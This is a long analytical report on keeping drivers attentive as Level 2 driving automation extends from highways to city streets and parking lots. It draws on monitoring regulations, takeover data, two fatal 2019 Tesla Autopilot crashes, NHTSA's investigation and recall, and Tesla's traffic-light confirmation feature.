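# Keeping drivers supervising when partial automation moves from highways to city streets and parking lots

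## What supervising a car involves on a highway, a city street and in a parking lot

Partial driving automation both steers a car and controls its speed, for minutes or hours at a time, while a human driver watches the road and stays responsible for the driving. Tesla's Autopilot and Ford's BlueCruise are examples. The engineering association SAE International ranks driving automation from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a car that can drive itself anywhere), and partial automation is Level 2. A Level 2 driver must keep watching however well the car is driving, whereas a Level 3 driver may, under certain conditions, stop watching until the car issues a request to take over. Some Level 2 systems are hands-free, so the driver may let go of the wheel but must still watch the road.

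Carmakers built the first of these systems for divided highways, where ramps replace intersections and nobody crosses the road. Newer systems also drive on city streets, which have traffic lights, driveways, cyclists and pedestrians, and some manoeuvre in parking lots. The driver's formal duty has not changed, but the driver now has to notice different things and has a different amount of time to act on them.

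*Road vehicles — Driver readiness and intervention management* (2025), a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), separates motion control (steering, accelerating and braking) from object and event detection and response, which means noticing things such as a truck or a red light and acting on them. A Level 2 system performs the motion control, and the driver "completes" the detection and response. The car also does much of the detection. It brakes for the vehicle ahead, and a city system may stop at signals. The driver's part is difficult mainly because it consists of the events that the system misses or handles badly, and nobody can list those events in advance.

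Part of the driver's remaining work depends on the operational design domain (ODD), the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions for which the maker designed the system. Sometimes the car reaches a system limit, where it detects that it is nearing the edge of what it can handle and issues a takeover request. In a system failure, the car handles a situation wrongly without warning, while still showing that it is active. The driver then has to notice the error and take over, which is why ISO makes the driver responsible for intervening "whether or not the system issues an alert signal".

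### How the car checks that the driver is watching

The older method of driver monitoring checks for hands on the steering wheel. A torque sensor already in the steering detects the small forces a hand applies to the rim, and capacitive sensors detect touch. Both detect only hands, so a driver who reads a text message with one hand on the wheel passes the test. The older United Nations rules for steering assistance, as ISO summarises them, also set generous time limits. A driver could take both hands off the wheel for 15 seconds before the car had to show a visual warning, and for 30 seconds before it had to add a sound.

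Camera systems track the driver's head and eyes. Testers distinguish "owl" movements, in which the head turns along with the gaze, from "lizard" movements, in which only the eyes move. Head tracking alone detects only owl movements. Eye tracking detects both unless something hides the eyes, so a study for the European Commission recommends using gaze as the main measure and head direction as the fallback.

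When the sensors indicate inattention, the car gives increasingly strong reminders. ISO describes a typical three-stage sequence in the American market of 2025. The first stage is a light, sound or vibration that stops once the driver looks back at the road. If the driver does not look back, they must also put their hands on the wheel, and they have to switch the system on again afterwards. If the driver ignores the last stage, the car may brake to a stop in its lane with the hazard lights on and then lock the driver out of the system until the next ignition cycle.

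*UN Regulation No 171* (2024) contains the rules of the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) for approving Level 2 systems. At speeds above 10 km/h, the car must show an eyes-on request after at most 5 seconds of continuous looking away. It must give a stronger reminder within 3 more seconds, and an instruction to take control at most 5 seconds after that. If the driver still does not respond, the car must start bringing itself to a stop no later than 10 seconds after the stronger reminder. A driver could therefore look away for up to 18 seconds, or 250 metres at 50 km/h, before the car has to start stopping. These limits are from the original 2024 text. GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules, records a draft series of amendments, with changes to driver monitoring, that went forward for a vote in June 2026.

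The other figure is a total of 10 seconds looking away from the road within any 30-second window, from Euro NCAP's *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026). Euro NCAP rates new cars for buyers, so a manufacturer that doesn't meet the standard loses points but can still sell the car. The cumulative limit is meant to catch drivers who look up from a phone every two seconds and so never reach a continuous limit. Euro NCAP also treats a single long glance as a distraction. The threshold is between 3 and 4 seconds, and the manufacturer declares the exact value under Euro NCAP's *Driver Monitoring Test Procedure* (2026).

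All of these limits are long by the standard of crash research. The European Transport Safety Council's *New Driver Monitoring Requirements for Assisted Driving* cites a 2006 study of everyday driving in which glances of more than two seconds at least doubled the risk of a crash or near-crash. Those drivers were steering for themselves, and it is an open question whether the risk also doubles while the car steers. ISO reports no direct evidence that the extra distraction under Level 2 raises crash risk.

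One reason for the longer limits is that drivers have to look away from the road ahead in order to drive. Seeing Machines, a company that sells monitoring systems, points out in *European NCAP Driver State Monitoring Protocols* (2026) that the places a driver should look and the places a driver should not are often close together. A camera that cannot tell them apart has to apply one short limit to both, so it warns drivers who are only checking their mirrors. UNECE acknowledges that current monitoring also cannot directly assess "cognitive disengagement", in which a driver faces the road but is thinking about something else.

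### What there is to watch for

The same 5 seconds cover very different things depending on where the car is.

| | Divided highway | City street | Parking lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| What can appear | Slowing or stopped vehicles, cut-ins, debris, lane closures | All of that, plus cross traffic, oncoming cars turning, cyclists, pedestrians | Pedestrians, small children, shopping carts, cars backing out, posts and kerbs |
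| From where | Mostly ahead and from the next lane | Ahead, both sides, from behind parked vehicles | Any direction, including behind |
| How early it is visible | Often some hundreds of metres | Anything from a block to a car's length | Often a few metres |
| Which rules apply | Few and steady: lane, speed, gap | Signals, signs, priority, turns, crossings, changing from block to block | Few markings; drivers and walkers settle priority between themselves |
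| Where the driver must look | Road ahead, mirrors | Road ahead, side streets, pavements, signals, mirrors | All round, including mirrors and the rear view |
| How severe an error is | Severe, because of speed | Severe, above all for people outside the car | Usually a dent; grave if it involves a child |

On a highway, errors tend to develop in a way the driver can follow. The car drifts towards the lane marking, or the gap to the traffic ahead shrinks and the car does not brake. On a city street, many errors are wrong decisions, such as going when the car should have yielded or picking the wrong lane for a turn. To catch one, the driver has to know the rule at that intersection and guess what the car is about to do, since a car that will stop late for a red light looks the same at first as one that will run it.

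Gaze monitoring is also harder to apply in city driving, because a driver at an intersection ought to look left and right through the side windows. Euro NCAP classes one long look through a side window as unrelated to driving, like a look at the glovebox or the passenger's footwell, but it classes repeated short looks through the same window as driving-related. Carmakers may set different limits for the two groups. Euro NCAP gives no points for warning drivers about driving-related glances, but it does give points for making collision warnings and automatic braking more sensitive while the driver looks elsewhere. That seems sensible, since it gives more time to respond to a hazard without penalizing the driver for checking the cross street. UNECE lets each manufacturer specify which areas are relevant to driving and when, except that the instrument panel never counts.

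In a parking lot, the gaze limits mostly don't apply. UNECE's eyes-on request applies above 10 km/h and Euro NCAP's distraction warnings apply from 20 km/h, so neither applies to a car moving at walking pace along a row of parked vehicles.

### Does a busy street keep the driver alert?

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper on industrial process control, makes the classic case against leaving a person to watch a machine. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to monitor the automatic system and take over when it goes wrong. Taking over requires skill that comes from doing the work. Bainbridge compared how operators move a process to a new level. An experienced operator makes few adjustments and the output settles smoothly, while an inexperienced one overshoots and corrects, so the output swings around the target. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an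 operator who has only watched for a long time may handle the process like a beginner when something has already gone wrong. Diagnosing the fault takes a separate, cognitive skill.

This argument applies only partly to cars. A process operator might go months without manual control, but most owners of a Level 2 car still drive by hand every week, so the concern about slow loss of skill is probably the weaker part of the argument. The short-term effects have better support. ISO cites work in which people using partial automation became worse at spotting a rare visual target in as little as 15 minutes. It also describes how the link between what drivers see and how they steer weakens while the car steers, even if they keep their hands on the wheel. Some of this evidence is weak. In one study, drivers oversteered after taking over, but the experimenters had also made the steering more sensitive,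 and ISO notes that this alone may explain the result.

All of that assumes the supervising driver has little to do, which is much truer of an empty highway than of a shopping street at rush hour. Perhaps the demands of the street keep the driver alert. ISO gives this idea some support, saying that vigilance may decline with a system that holds its lane reliably and stay high with one that often needs the driver to step in.

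In *Effects of Cognitive Distraction and Driving Environment Complexity on Adaptive Cruise Control*, Halin, Van Droogenbroeck and Devue (2025) had 29 people complete six simulated drives of about eight minutes each, through a small town and onto a highway. Participants could switch adaptive cruise control on and off whenever they liked. The system manages speed and following distance while the driver steers. Traffic ranged from 37 to 80 vehicles, and the hardest version included roadworks. Participants used the cruise control for less of the time in the more complex settings, so drivers seem to take over more of the driving when the road gets difficult.

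That is weak evidence about busy streets, though. The drivers steered throughout, so the study reveals little about people who have handed over the steering as well. Pressing the brake pedal in this simulator neither slowed the car nor switched off cruise control while it was active, which would discourage anyone from using it in dense traffic. Cruise control use also did not change significantly when the experimenters gave drivers mental arithmetic, so drivers with less attention to spare did not take back more of the driving. Halin and colleagues found mixed results in their review of earlier work. Dense traffic raised drivers' workload and stress in one experiment, but in another the difference between rural and suburban roads had little effect on sleepiness.

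Heavy traffic may not keep drivers vigilant, because ISO attributes high vigilance to the need to intervene, and traffic is only a proxy for that need. A driver who has to correct a poor city system every few minutes stays alert, but a good system might drive the same crowded street for weeks without a serious mistake, and its driver learns that the car can handle it. UNECE says in the introduction to its regulation that drivers trust a better system more and supervise it less. Watching the road does not solve this by itself. In one test-track study that ISO cites, 21 of 76 participants hit an obstacle with their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. A busy street probably does help against boredom, but it may do very little against misplaced trust, and it leaves drivers less time to recover when the car makes a mistake.

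### How much time there is

A rough calculation gives the scale. The numbers are illustrative and describe no particular crash. Suppose something blocks the car's path at distance d, the car is travelling at speed v, the system does nothing, and the driver can brake at a deceleration a. Stopping takes a distance of v²/2a. Whatever is left of d is the distance the car can cover before the driver has to be braking, and dividing by v turns that into time:

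slack = (d − v²/2a) / v

Take a = 8 m/s², which is hard braking on a dry road.

| Situation | Speed | Distance when first visible | Distance needed to stop | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped car on a divided highway | 110 km/h | 200 m | 58 m | about 4.6 s |
| Pedestrian stepping out on a city street | 50 km/h | 20 m | 12 m | about 0.6 s |
| Child beside a car in a parking lot | 8 km/h | 3 m | 0.3 m | about 1.2 s |

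The slack is the time the driver has to see the hazard, realise that the car is not going to brake, and move a foot to the brake pedal. ISO puts response times to a takeover request at 1 to 3 seconds, but in a system failure the driver gets no request.

If a driver looks away just as a hazard appears, the 5-second gaze limit does not trigger a reminder in time in any of the three settings. On the highway, the driver runs out of time to respond to the stopped car about 0.4 seconds before the first reminder is due. On the city street, the car reaches the pedestrian after 1.4 seconds, more than three and a half seconds before the reminder. In the parking lot, no reminder is due because the car is moving too slowly for the requirement to apply. A two-second glance, which all of these limits permit, is longer than the slack on the street and in the parking lot. Gaze limits can break a habit of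 not watching, but they cannot ensure that the driver is watching when a particular pedestrian appears.

The city street result also depends heavily on the assumptions. If the car brakes at 5 m/s² instead of 8, the highway driver still has about 3.5 seconds to react, but the city driver has only 0.05. Even braking at 8 m/s², a city driver who takes one second to react hits the pedestrian at about 35 km/h, and one who takes 1.5 seconds reaches the pedestrian before starting to brake.

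Someone driving by hand has the same 0.6 seconds, so automation is only partly to blame. But a careful person driving by hand sees the row of parked vans and slows down before anyone steps out. When the system sets the speed, the supervising driver has to judge that the car is going too fast for the street and overrule the system before anything goes wrong. That is much more to expect of a supervisor than braking for a visible obstacle.

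Lower speeds, however, reduce the harm a collision causes. Energy grows with the square of speed, so a car at 8 km/h carries about a fortieth of the energy it has at 50 km/h, and most parking-lot errors end in scraped paint. Even at that speed, a car can seriously injure a person small enough to go under a wheel.

### What recorded takeovers look like

The calculation treats braking as instant and complete, which is simpler than what happens in real takeovers. The largest recent collection of real takeovers is ADAS-TO, a public dataset that Wang and Zhou (2026) assembled in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*. It contains 16,446 clips from 364 drivers and 99 vehicle models, each lasting 20 seconds and centred on the moment the automation disengaged. The clips come from cars running openpilot, open-source driver-assistance software that owners install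 themselves. In about two-thirds of the clips, openpilot only logged data while the car's factory system did the driving.

Wang and Zhou analyzed 6,206 takeovers in which the car was simply holding its lane or following traffic. In 65.6% of those that involved braking or steering, the driver had begun to act before the system disengaged. The median lead was 0.08 seconds, and pressing the brake is a common way to switch such a system off, so this order of events mostly reflects drivers braking and the automation disengaging in response. This is consistent with drivers often stepping in on their own judgment, though Wang and Zhou caution that the timing does not identify what triggered each disengagement.

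Time to collision is the number of seconds until impact if neither vehicle changes speed or course. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation disengaged. In 78.5% of these cases, time to collision fell lower in the five seconds after disengagement than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after disengagement. The danger typically kept growing for a while after the driver took over, because braking force takes time to build and the gap keeps shrinking meanwhile, and a slack of 0.6 seconds is too short to allow for this.

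Wang and Zhou also reviewed 749 of the more critical takeovers by hand. The most common situation, in 43% of them, was a rapid approach to a vehicle in the same lane. In about 30% of those approaches, the vehicle ahead was plainly visible on the video but was missing from the car's logged data, appeared there late or was recorded inconsistently. These discrepancies could indicate a system failure, although the recordings cannot show which component, if any, was at fault.

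The selection is a serious limitation for city streets. Wang and Zhou left out takeovers around turns, lane changes and stops at red lights or stop signs, because a driver who brakes for a light the system was never built to handle is acting as planned, not correcting an error. In the full dataset, they labelled 4,192 clips as turning, 3,090 as stopping for traffic control and 2,581 as lane changing. Turns and traffic-control stops make up 44% of the dataset. The selection kept slow urban car-following but dropped most of what separates a city street from a highway. Sorting the clips was not clear-cut either. Team members who relabelled 325 clips blind agreed with the original label 79.4% of the time.

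The dataset's clips contain forward video and vehicle signals but no recording of the driver's face, so they cannot show which drivers were watching the road before taking over. Every clip also contains a disengagement, so the dataset leaves out cases in which a driver should have taken over but never did.

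## Autopilot outside divided highways: the crashes and the 2023 recall

Crash investigations cover drivers who should have taken over and never did. Two American crashes in early 2019 are unusually well documented, and in both the driver was using Tesla's Autopilot on a road Tesla had not designed it for.

Autopilot combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, Tesla's adaptive cruise control, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Tesla's owner's manual said Autosteer was only for highways and limited-access roads, and ruled out city streets. But the software let drivers switch Autopilot on wherever the lane markings were good enough, including on many roads with driveways and stop signs. A system that follows lane markings works as well on those roads as on a highway until someone pulls out of a driveway.

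### Delray Beach

On 1 March 2019, shortly before dawn, a Tesla Model 3 drove under a semitrailer in Delray Beach, Florida, killing the car's driver. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reconstructed the crash from video and the car's logs in *Collision Between Car Operating with Partial Driving Automation and Truck-Tractor Semitrailer*.

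The road, US 441, looked much like a divided highway, with two lanes each way, an earthen median and a limit of 55 mph (89 km/h). But 34 side roads and driveways joined it within five miles, with no traffic signals. A truck leaving a farm slowed at its stop sign but did not stop, and crossed the road at about 11 mph (18 km/h). The Tesla was traveling at 69 mph (111 km/h). Neither the driver nor the car braked or steered to avoid the truck.

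The driver took this road to work every day. He switched on cruise control 12.3 seconds before the impact and Autosteer 2.4 seconds later, so Autopilot steered for less than ten seconds. For the last 7.7 seconds, the car detected no force from his hands on the wheel. He was sober, and he was not texting or on a call. The car monitored him only through steering torque, so nobody knows where he was looking.

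That check was also slow to remind drivers to hold the wheel. The first reminder came after 10 seconds at 90 mph, about 25 seconds at 69 mph and 60 seconds at 25 mph, so drivers could go longest without one at city-street speeds. On US 441, the car would have travelled about 770 metres before the first reminder. Tesla told the NTSB that its collision warning and automatic emergency braking were not designed for crossing traffic or for preventing crashes at high speed. The braking system also needed matching detections of an object from the camera and the radar, which it never received.

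The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would have seen the truck in time. That seems right, but only just. Another car passed in front of the truck about 4 seconds before the crash, and the truck started across after that. Stopping from 69 mph takes about 60 metres at the hard braking rate of 8 m/s² used earlier, so the driver had at most about 2 seconds to react. If he looked away when his hands left the wheel, a car following the 5-second limit in the European rules would have prompted him 2.7 seconds before impact. That would have left him about 0.8 seconds to react, so even with better monitoring, the prompt might have come too late.

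The NTSB found that the probable cause was the truck driver's failure to yield, combined with the Tesla driver's inattention due to "overreliance on automation". The NTSB inferred the overreliance. A light grip on the wheel may not register as torque, and the Tesla driver's wife described him as vigilant when he used Autopilot. He didn't brake or swerve, which is better evidence that he wasn't watching. The NTSB's contributing factors included Tesla's failure to limit Autopilot to the conditions it was designed for.

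### Key Largo

Eight weeks later, George McGee's Tesla Model S ran through a T-intersection near Key Largo, Florida, and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The collision killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured Dillon Angulo, who were standing beside the Tahoe. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of which were undisputed before trial.

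Card Sound Road is an undivided two-lane rural road with curves, few lights, and people and vehicles often at the roadside. The car's software recognized that it was not a highway, so cruise control capped the speed at 45 mph (72 km/h). McGee overrode the cap by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph (100 km/h) while Autosteer kept steering. About 66 seconds before the crash, the car displayed a message that cruise control would not brake. Tesla and the plaintiffs disagreed about whether the override had also disabled emergency braking.

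McGee had dropped his phone during a call to an airline and reached down for it, according to Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects Following 70-Page Summary Judgment*. The car's sensors detected the stop sign, the stop line, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but the car did not sound a warning or brake. Autopilot shut itself off with a visual alert 1.65 seconds before impact.

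McGee had far more time to react than the driver in Delray Beach. He acknowledged that he would have had a clear view of the intersection from at least 1,000 feet away. At his speed, that was about 11 seconds, enough time for almost anyone looking at the road to stop.

The car again checked only for torque on the wheel, but this time it had repeatedly detected the driver's inattention in the months before the crash. After three warnings, a driver got a "strikeout" and lost Autopilot until he shifted into Park. McGee got 23 strikeouts in three months. He often just pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and carried on. On average, he had Autopilot back in 2.5 minutes. The lockout was so easy to clear that it gave him no reason to change. On the day of the crash, he already had one strikeout and was one chime away from another.

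The families sued Tesla. The judge let them argue that Autopilot's design was defective because drivers could activate it on roads it could not handle and because it did too little to keep drivers attentive (Marquette University Law School). On 1 August 2025, a jury returned a verdict of $243 million against Tesla (Hanson Bridgett, *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict*, 2025). Jurors found Tesla 33% responsible, and Claims Journal (2026) reports that Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, finding that the evidence "more than supported" it.

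Tesla appealed, and the case was still pending in July 2026, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) filed a brief arguing against any legal duty to adopt non-standard safety features. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the appeals court to reverse the verdict or at least cut the $200 million in punitive damages, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Even if the verdict stands, it probably would not establish that cars must block these systems on roads they weren't designed for, because the jury also heard the argument that driver monitoring was too weak.

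### Should the car refuse to switch on?

In 2017, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) recommended that Tesla and five other carmakers build in safeguards that confine Level 2 systems to the conditions they were designed for. The recommendation followed a 2016 crash in Williston, Florida, in which a Tesla on Autopilot hit a crossing truck. The NTSB also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which oversees recalls, to develop a way to verify that carmakers had built in these safeguards. NHTSA declined and said it would act if it found a defect. The NTSB classed the other five carmakers' replies as acceptable, but Tesla sent no official reply.

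Tesla did answer during the investigation of another fatal crash, arguing that ODD limits do not apply to a Level 2 system because "the driver determines the acceptable operating environment". It also argued that Autopilot is safe on undivided roads if the driver stays attentive.

Tesla is right that, under the SAE standard, a Level 2 driver decides when to engage the system. But the plaintiffs in the Key Largo case pointed out that the same guidance treats only Level 5 as free of ODD limits. The district court noted that Tesla's software already blocked Autosteer when the seatbelt was unfastened, a door was open or the headlights were off. The car could also look up the class of road it was on, which is how it applied the 45 mph cap. Given these existing restrictions, it is hard to see why Tesla should have left cross traffic entirely to the driver.

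Tesla's position also depends on drivers knowing when they have left the ODD. Farah, Bhusari and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Analysis to Assess the Operational Design Domain of Lane Keeping*, tested this near Amsterdam's Schiphol airport. Nineteen licensed drivers used a Tesla Model S after a Tesla safety driver introduced them to its lane-keeping system. In four situations, the participants said whether the system was inside its ODD, outside it, or possibly either, and the researchers compared their answers with the manufacturer's manual.

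| Situation | Status under the manual | Answers that did not match | How the car kept its lane |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle to moderate curve | Inside | 6.25% | Closest to the centre, least variation |
| Well-lit tunnel | Inside | 12.5% | Close to the centre |
| City road without edge markings | Outside | 68.7% | Well to the left, with considerable variation |
| Near an off-ramp | Neither clearly inside nor outside | 81.2% | Slightly left, most variation |

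Participants answered well for places where the system was meant to be used, but badly for other places. Having driven a Tesla before made no significant difference. The off-ramp figure probably overstates the problem, since the correct answer there was "maybe". The result relevant to Autopilot is the one for the city road, where about two-thirds of answers were wrong even though the car was visibly wandering in its lane.

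This is a small study. The percentages fit 16 answers per situation, so the city-road figure would be 11 people. Someone who answered "inside" every time would also be right on the curve and in the tunnel and wrong in the other two places. The participants may therefore have had only a general belief that the system works and no sense of the boundary, which would be worse for Tesla's argument.

The two Florida roads were probably harder to judge than the Dutch one. They had lane markings that Autosteer could follow, so a driver could not tell from the steering that anything was wrong. They were outside the ODD mostly because of cross traffic. On most trips no truck pulls out, so a commuter who uses Autopilot on US 441 every morning sees it work there day after day.

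Knowing the rule may not be enough either. McGee accepted that stopping for the sign was his job and that the car would not stop for it, but he testified that he expected the car to stop for a parked vehicle.

No one can prove that blocking Autopilot on these roads would have prevented either crash. The plaintiffs' own experts conceded that it would not have stopped McGee from speeding, and drivers without Autopilot run the same stop sign. The counterargument is that having to steer makes drivers pay some attention, because most people know that if they let go of the wheel on a winding road to search the floor, they will soon start to leave the lane. The court considered this reasonable enough to put to a jury. It is plausible for Delray Beach too, where a driver steering for himself would at least have had his hands on the wheel.

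Blocking also makes the map part of the safety system, and maps are sometimes wrong. If the map marks a road with driveways as limited-access, the car allows Autopilot there, as Tesla did anyway in 2019. With blocking, though, a driver who has learned to trust the restriction may watch less closely. If the map marks a highway as an ordinary road, the driver temporarily loses Autopilot. When this happens mid-trip, the car has to hand back the steering at a moment the driver did not choose, so a sensible design would give plenty of warning.

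The rule also has to depend on whether traffic can enter the road from the side. US 441 has a median, so a ban on using Autopilot on undivided roads would not have stopped the Delray Beach driver from using it there. Even a perfect road map leaves out the weather. In *Operational Design Domain Requirements for Improved Performance of Lane Assistance Systems*, Reddy, Farah and colleagues (2020) found that their two test cars were worst at detecting lane markings in rain on streetlit roads at night.

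The most serious objection to blocking Autosteer is that doing so might remove a safety benefit. On a two-lane road, Autosteer could keep a drowsy driver from drifting into oncoming traffic, and those crashes are often fatal. Weighing that benefit against crashes at intersections would require crash rates per mile on the same kinds of road, with and without Autosteer, which the American crash counts do not provide. A carmaker could block Autosteer and still keep emergency braking and collision warnings, which do not depend on it. Blocking seems the better choice for a system that can't respond to stop signs or crossing trucks, but this remains uncertain. The plaintiffs' experts testified that General Motors and Ford already confine their systems this way. Tesla objected that those systems are hands-free and so need stricter safeguards.

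### What the regulator found

NHTSA opened an investigation in 2021 after Teslas on Autopilot hit emergency vehicles, widened it in 2022 to examine whether Autopilot undermines the driver's supervision, and closed it on 25 April 2024. Its closing summary, *Autopilot System Driver Controls* (2024), describes 956 reported crashes. Investigators set aside 489 because the data were insufficient, another vehicle was at fault, Autopilot was not in use or the crash was otherwise unrelated. These exclusions also removed 75 crashes involving an early version of Full Self-Driving, Tesla's later software for city streets.

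That left 467 crashes. In 211, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path that an attentive driver had time to respond to. In another 145, the car left the road in low-traction conditions such as rain. In the remaining 111, the driver had switched Autosteer off by moving the wheel, apparently by accident, while cruise control kept the car moving. Autopilot was prone to this because it resisted manual steering and then disengaged, whereas the competing systems NHTSA tested let the driver steer and resumed lane centring afterwards.

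NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) reports how long the hazard was visible before 109 of the frontal crashes. It was visible for at least 5 seconds in 59 of them, including 19 where it was visible for at least 10, and for less than 2 seconds in only 8. Investigators could establish the driver's response in 135 incidents, and in 82% of these the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all. These drivers had been meeting Tesla's monitoring criteria. NHTSA concluded that Tesla had paired a weak system for engaging drivers with a system that would operate almost anywhere, and it called the result a "critical safety gap".

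The published tables sort these crashes by type of collision, not by road, so it is harder to say how many happened off highways. One example is a fatal crash in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023, when a Model Y on Autopilot hit a tractor-trailer turning across a rural highway, much as in Delray Beach. Others may be missing from the 211 because NHTSA set aside 165 crashes as the other vehicle's fault. That group could include crashes in which a truck failed to yield but a watching driver would have avoided the collision. Blocking Autopilot by road type would do little for cars that slid off wet highways.

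The counts are not crash rates. The crashes Tesla learns of automatically are mostly those that set off airbags or similar devices, and only 18% of police-reported crashes set off airbags.

### The recall and what it changed

On 12 December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 cars, nearly every Autopilot-equipped Tesla in the United States, and sent out a software update. The update made driver monitoring stricter but did not block Autopilot on any type of road.

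Sources differ on where the extra checks applied. The recall notice, as quoted by the Tesla news site Teslarati, lists additional checks when the driver engages Autosteer, while the car is "outside controlled access highways", and when it approaches traffic controls such as signals and stop signs. NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, describes the change more narrowly, as stricter attentiveness requirements "when approaching traffic controls off-highway".

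The difference matters on a road like US 441, where there were no signals and the stop sign faced the truck. Under NHTSA's description, nothing there would have triggered the stricter check, though the stop sign at Key Largo would have. Neither wording gives a distance or a time, and in the letter NHTSA asks Tesla to explain the triggering criteria.

Tesla also enlarged the reminder text, moved it higher on the screen in two models and offered a simpler way to engage Autopilot. With this option, overriding the steering turns off all of Autopilot at once. The change most relevant to McGee was a one-week suspension of Autopilot after three or five strikeouts, depending on whether the car has a usable cabin camera.

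Mary Cummings, an expert for the plaintiffs, thought this rule would "probably" have kept McGee off Autopilot on the day of the crash. A rough calculation suggests that was optimistic. At 23 strikeouts in about 13 weeks, he would have reached five in just under three weeks, lost Autopilot for a week, and then started again. Autopilot would have been unavailable about a quarter of the time, or a little over a third under the three-strikeout limit. The case for suspension as a deterrent is stronger, since McGee plainly hated being without Autopilot, but the evidence that suspensions change behaviour is thin. Alan Moore, the plaintiffs' engineering expert, relied on informal conversations with Tesla owners. The court added that Tesla would hardly have introduced the rule if it expected no effect.

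On the day NHTSA closed the investigation, it opened a review of whether the recall worked, including for use "in environments the system is not designed for", according to its *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness*. By then it had counted 20 crashes in cars with the update installed: 9 frontal, 6 in low traction and 5 after accidental steering overrides. When its test centre covered the cabin camera, warnings started no earlier than before the recall, which suggests that the update did little to speed up warnings in cars that rely on steering torque alone. NHTSA also objected that the simpler engagement method was off by default in recalled cars and that drivers could change the setting while driving.

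Twenty crashes in about four and a half months is weak evidence of an improvement over the 216 in the same three categories in roughly the year to August 2023. The count of 20 was preliminary, the update reached cars gradually, and NHTSA did not yet know how many miles cars had driven with it installed. In May 2024, the agency asked Tesla for that mileage, along with weekly counts of the warnings that the stricter off-highway check produced.

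Those figures would be strong evidence of whether the recall worked. It is unclear whether NHTSA has since reached a conclusion. By January 2026, Tesla had updated 2,007,492 cars, almost 99% of the total, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026).

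## Designs that keep the driver acting: confirmed manoeuvres and shared steering

The 2023 recall made Tesla's cars check the driver's attention more strictly, but it gave the driver nothing more to do. Other designs try to keep drivers involved by making them act. A car can wait for the driver to confirm a manoeuvre before making it, or let the driver steer while the system is also steering.

### Tesla's traffic-light confirmation

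In April 2020, Tesla released Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control to American customers who had its Full Self-Driving package. The feature worked with cruise control alone or with Autosteer, and it slowed the car for every traffic light it detected, including green ones. According to the release notes, which Electrek reproduced, the car displayed a notice that it was about to slow down and a red line on the screen showing where it would stop. To continue, the driver pushed down the gear selector or briefly pressed the accelerator "to confirm that it is safe to proceed". If the driver did nothing, the car stopped at the line, even at a green light.

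According to Tesla's *Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control*, a page of the owner's manual for Iceland as of July 2026, the car may still stop after the driver confirms if the light changes before it reaches the intersection. The driver then has to press again. At a stop sign, the car ignores a press made before it has stopped. The feature never makes turns, so the driver has to steer through them, which cancels Autosteer.

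Tesla soon began to remove the confirmation. In June 2020, an update let the car follow another vehicle through a green light without confirmation, as long as it was not in a turning lane, according to Drive Tesla's *Tesla updates Traffic Light and Stop Sign Control for green lights*. The car also had to detect hands on the wheel, according to the American manual as reported by Teslarati. By October, the car could also cross some intersections with no vehicle ahead if the path was straight, according to Electrek's *Tesla pushes new software update* (2020). The driver still had to confirm if the car was already stopped at the light when it turned green. The Icelandic manual still requires the driver to confirm with a press whenever no car is ahead.

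Tesla gave safety and data collection as its reasons. About a week after the April release, chief executive Elon Musk told investors that the car could do much more, but that Tesla was enabling only functions it felt good about and considered "probably a safety improvement", according to AllMind's *TSLA Q1 2020 Earnings Call*. He also said drivers were "labeling reality" whenever they acted at an intersection, which gave Tesla training data. Electrek reported that he planned to use this data to make the confirmation unnecessary. Tesla had already done the same with automatic lane changes, which at first needed the driver's confirmation.

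The release also went against the NTSB's advice to limit where Autopilot could operate, as TribLive noted at the time.

### What a confirmation proves

A press to confirm a manoeuvre proves that the driver was awake and responded to the car, but not that they looked at the light or checked the side street. The torque check on the steering wheel has a similar limitation.

The more valuable part of the 2020 design was probably that the car stopped at the line if the driver did not confirm, for example because they were reading a message. Each relaxation let the car continue through some green lights without confirmation, even if the driver was inattentive. But the manual warns that stopping at a green light may confuse other drivers and lead to a collision, so Tesla had a safety reason as well as a commercial one to drop the confirmation.

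Confirmation can also become a reflex. At a green light, it is almost always right to go. A commuter who meets 20 green lights a day would press about 400 times in a month of workdays and might never have a reason not to. Pressing also brings an immediate reward, because the car stops slowing down, and at some signals the manual lets drivers press as soon as the red line appears. Many drivers would very likely end up pressing automatically, much as people dismiss cookie notices. Once a driver would press even when inattentive, the press is no longer evidence of attention. This is inferred from how the task works, and there seem to be no studies measuring it.

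Another weakness is that the prompt appears only at intersections the car has detected. According to the manual, the car will not slow down or stop if the screen shows no red line. A tree or a large vehicle can hide a traffic light, and the maps do not include every signal. Confirmation does little against these missed detections, because a driver who has learned to wait for the prompt is badly prepared when none appears.

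The feature might not have prevented either of the Florida crashes. At Delray Beach, only the truck had a stop sign, and according to the manual, the car drives straight past a side road without slowing if there is no traffic control. At Key Largo, the car detected the stop sign, so the feature could have helped a driver who was leaving the speed to cruise control, but McGee was overriding cruise control with the accelerator.

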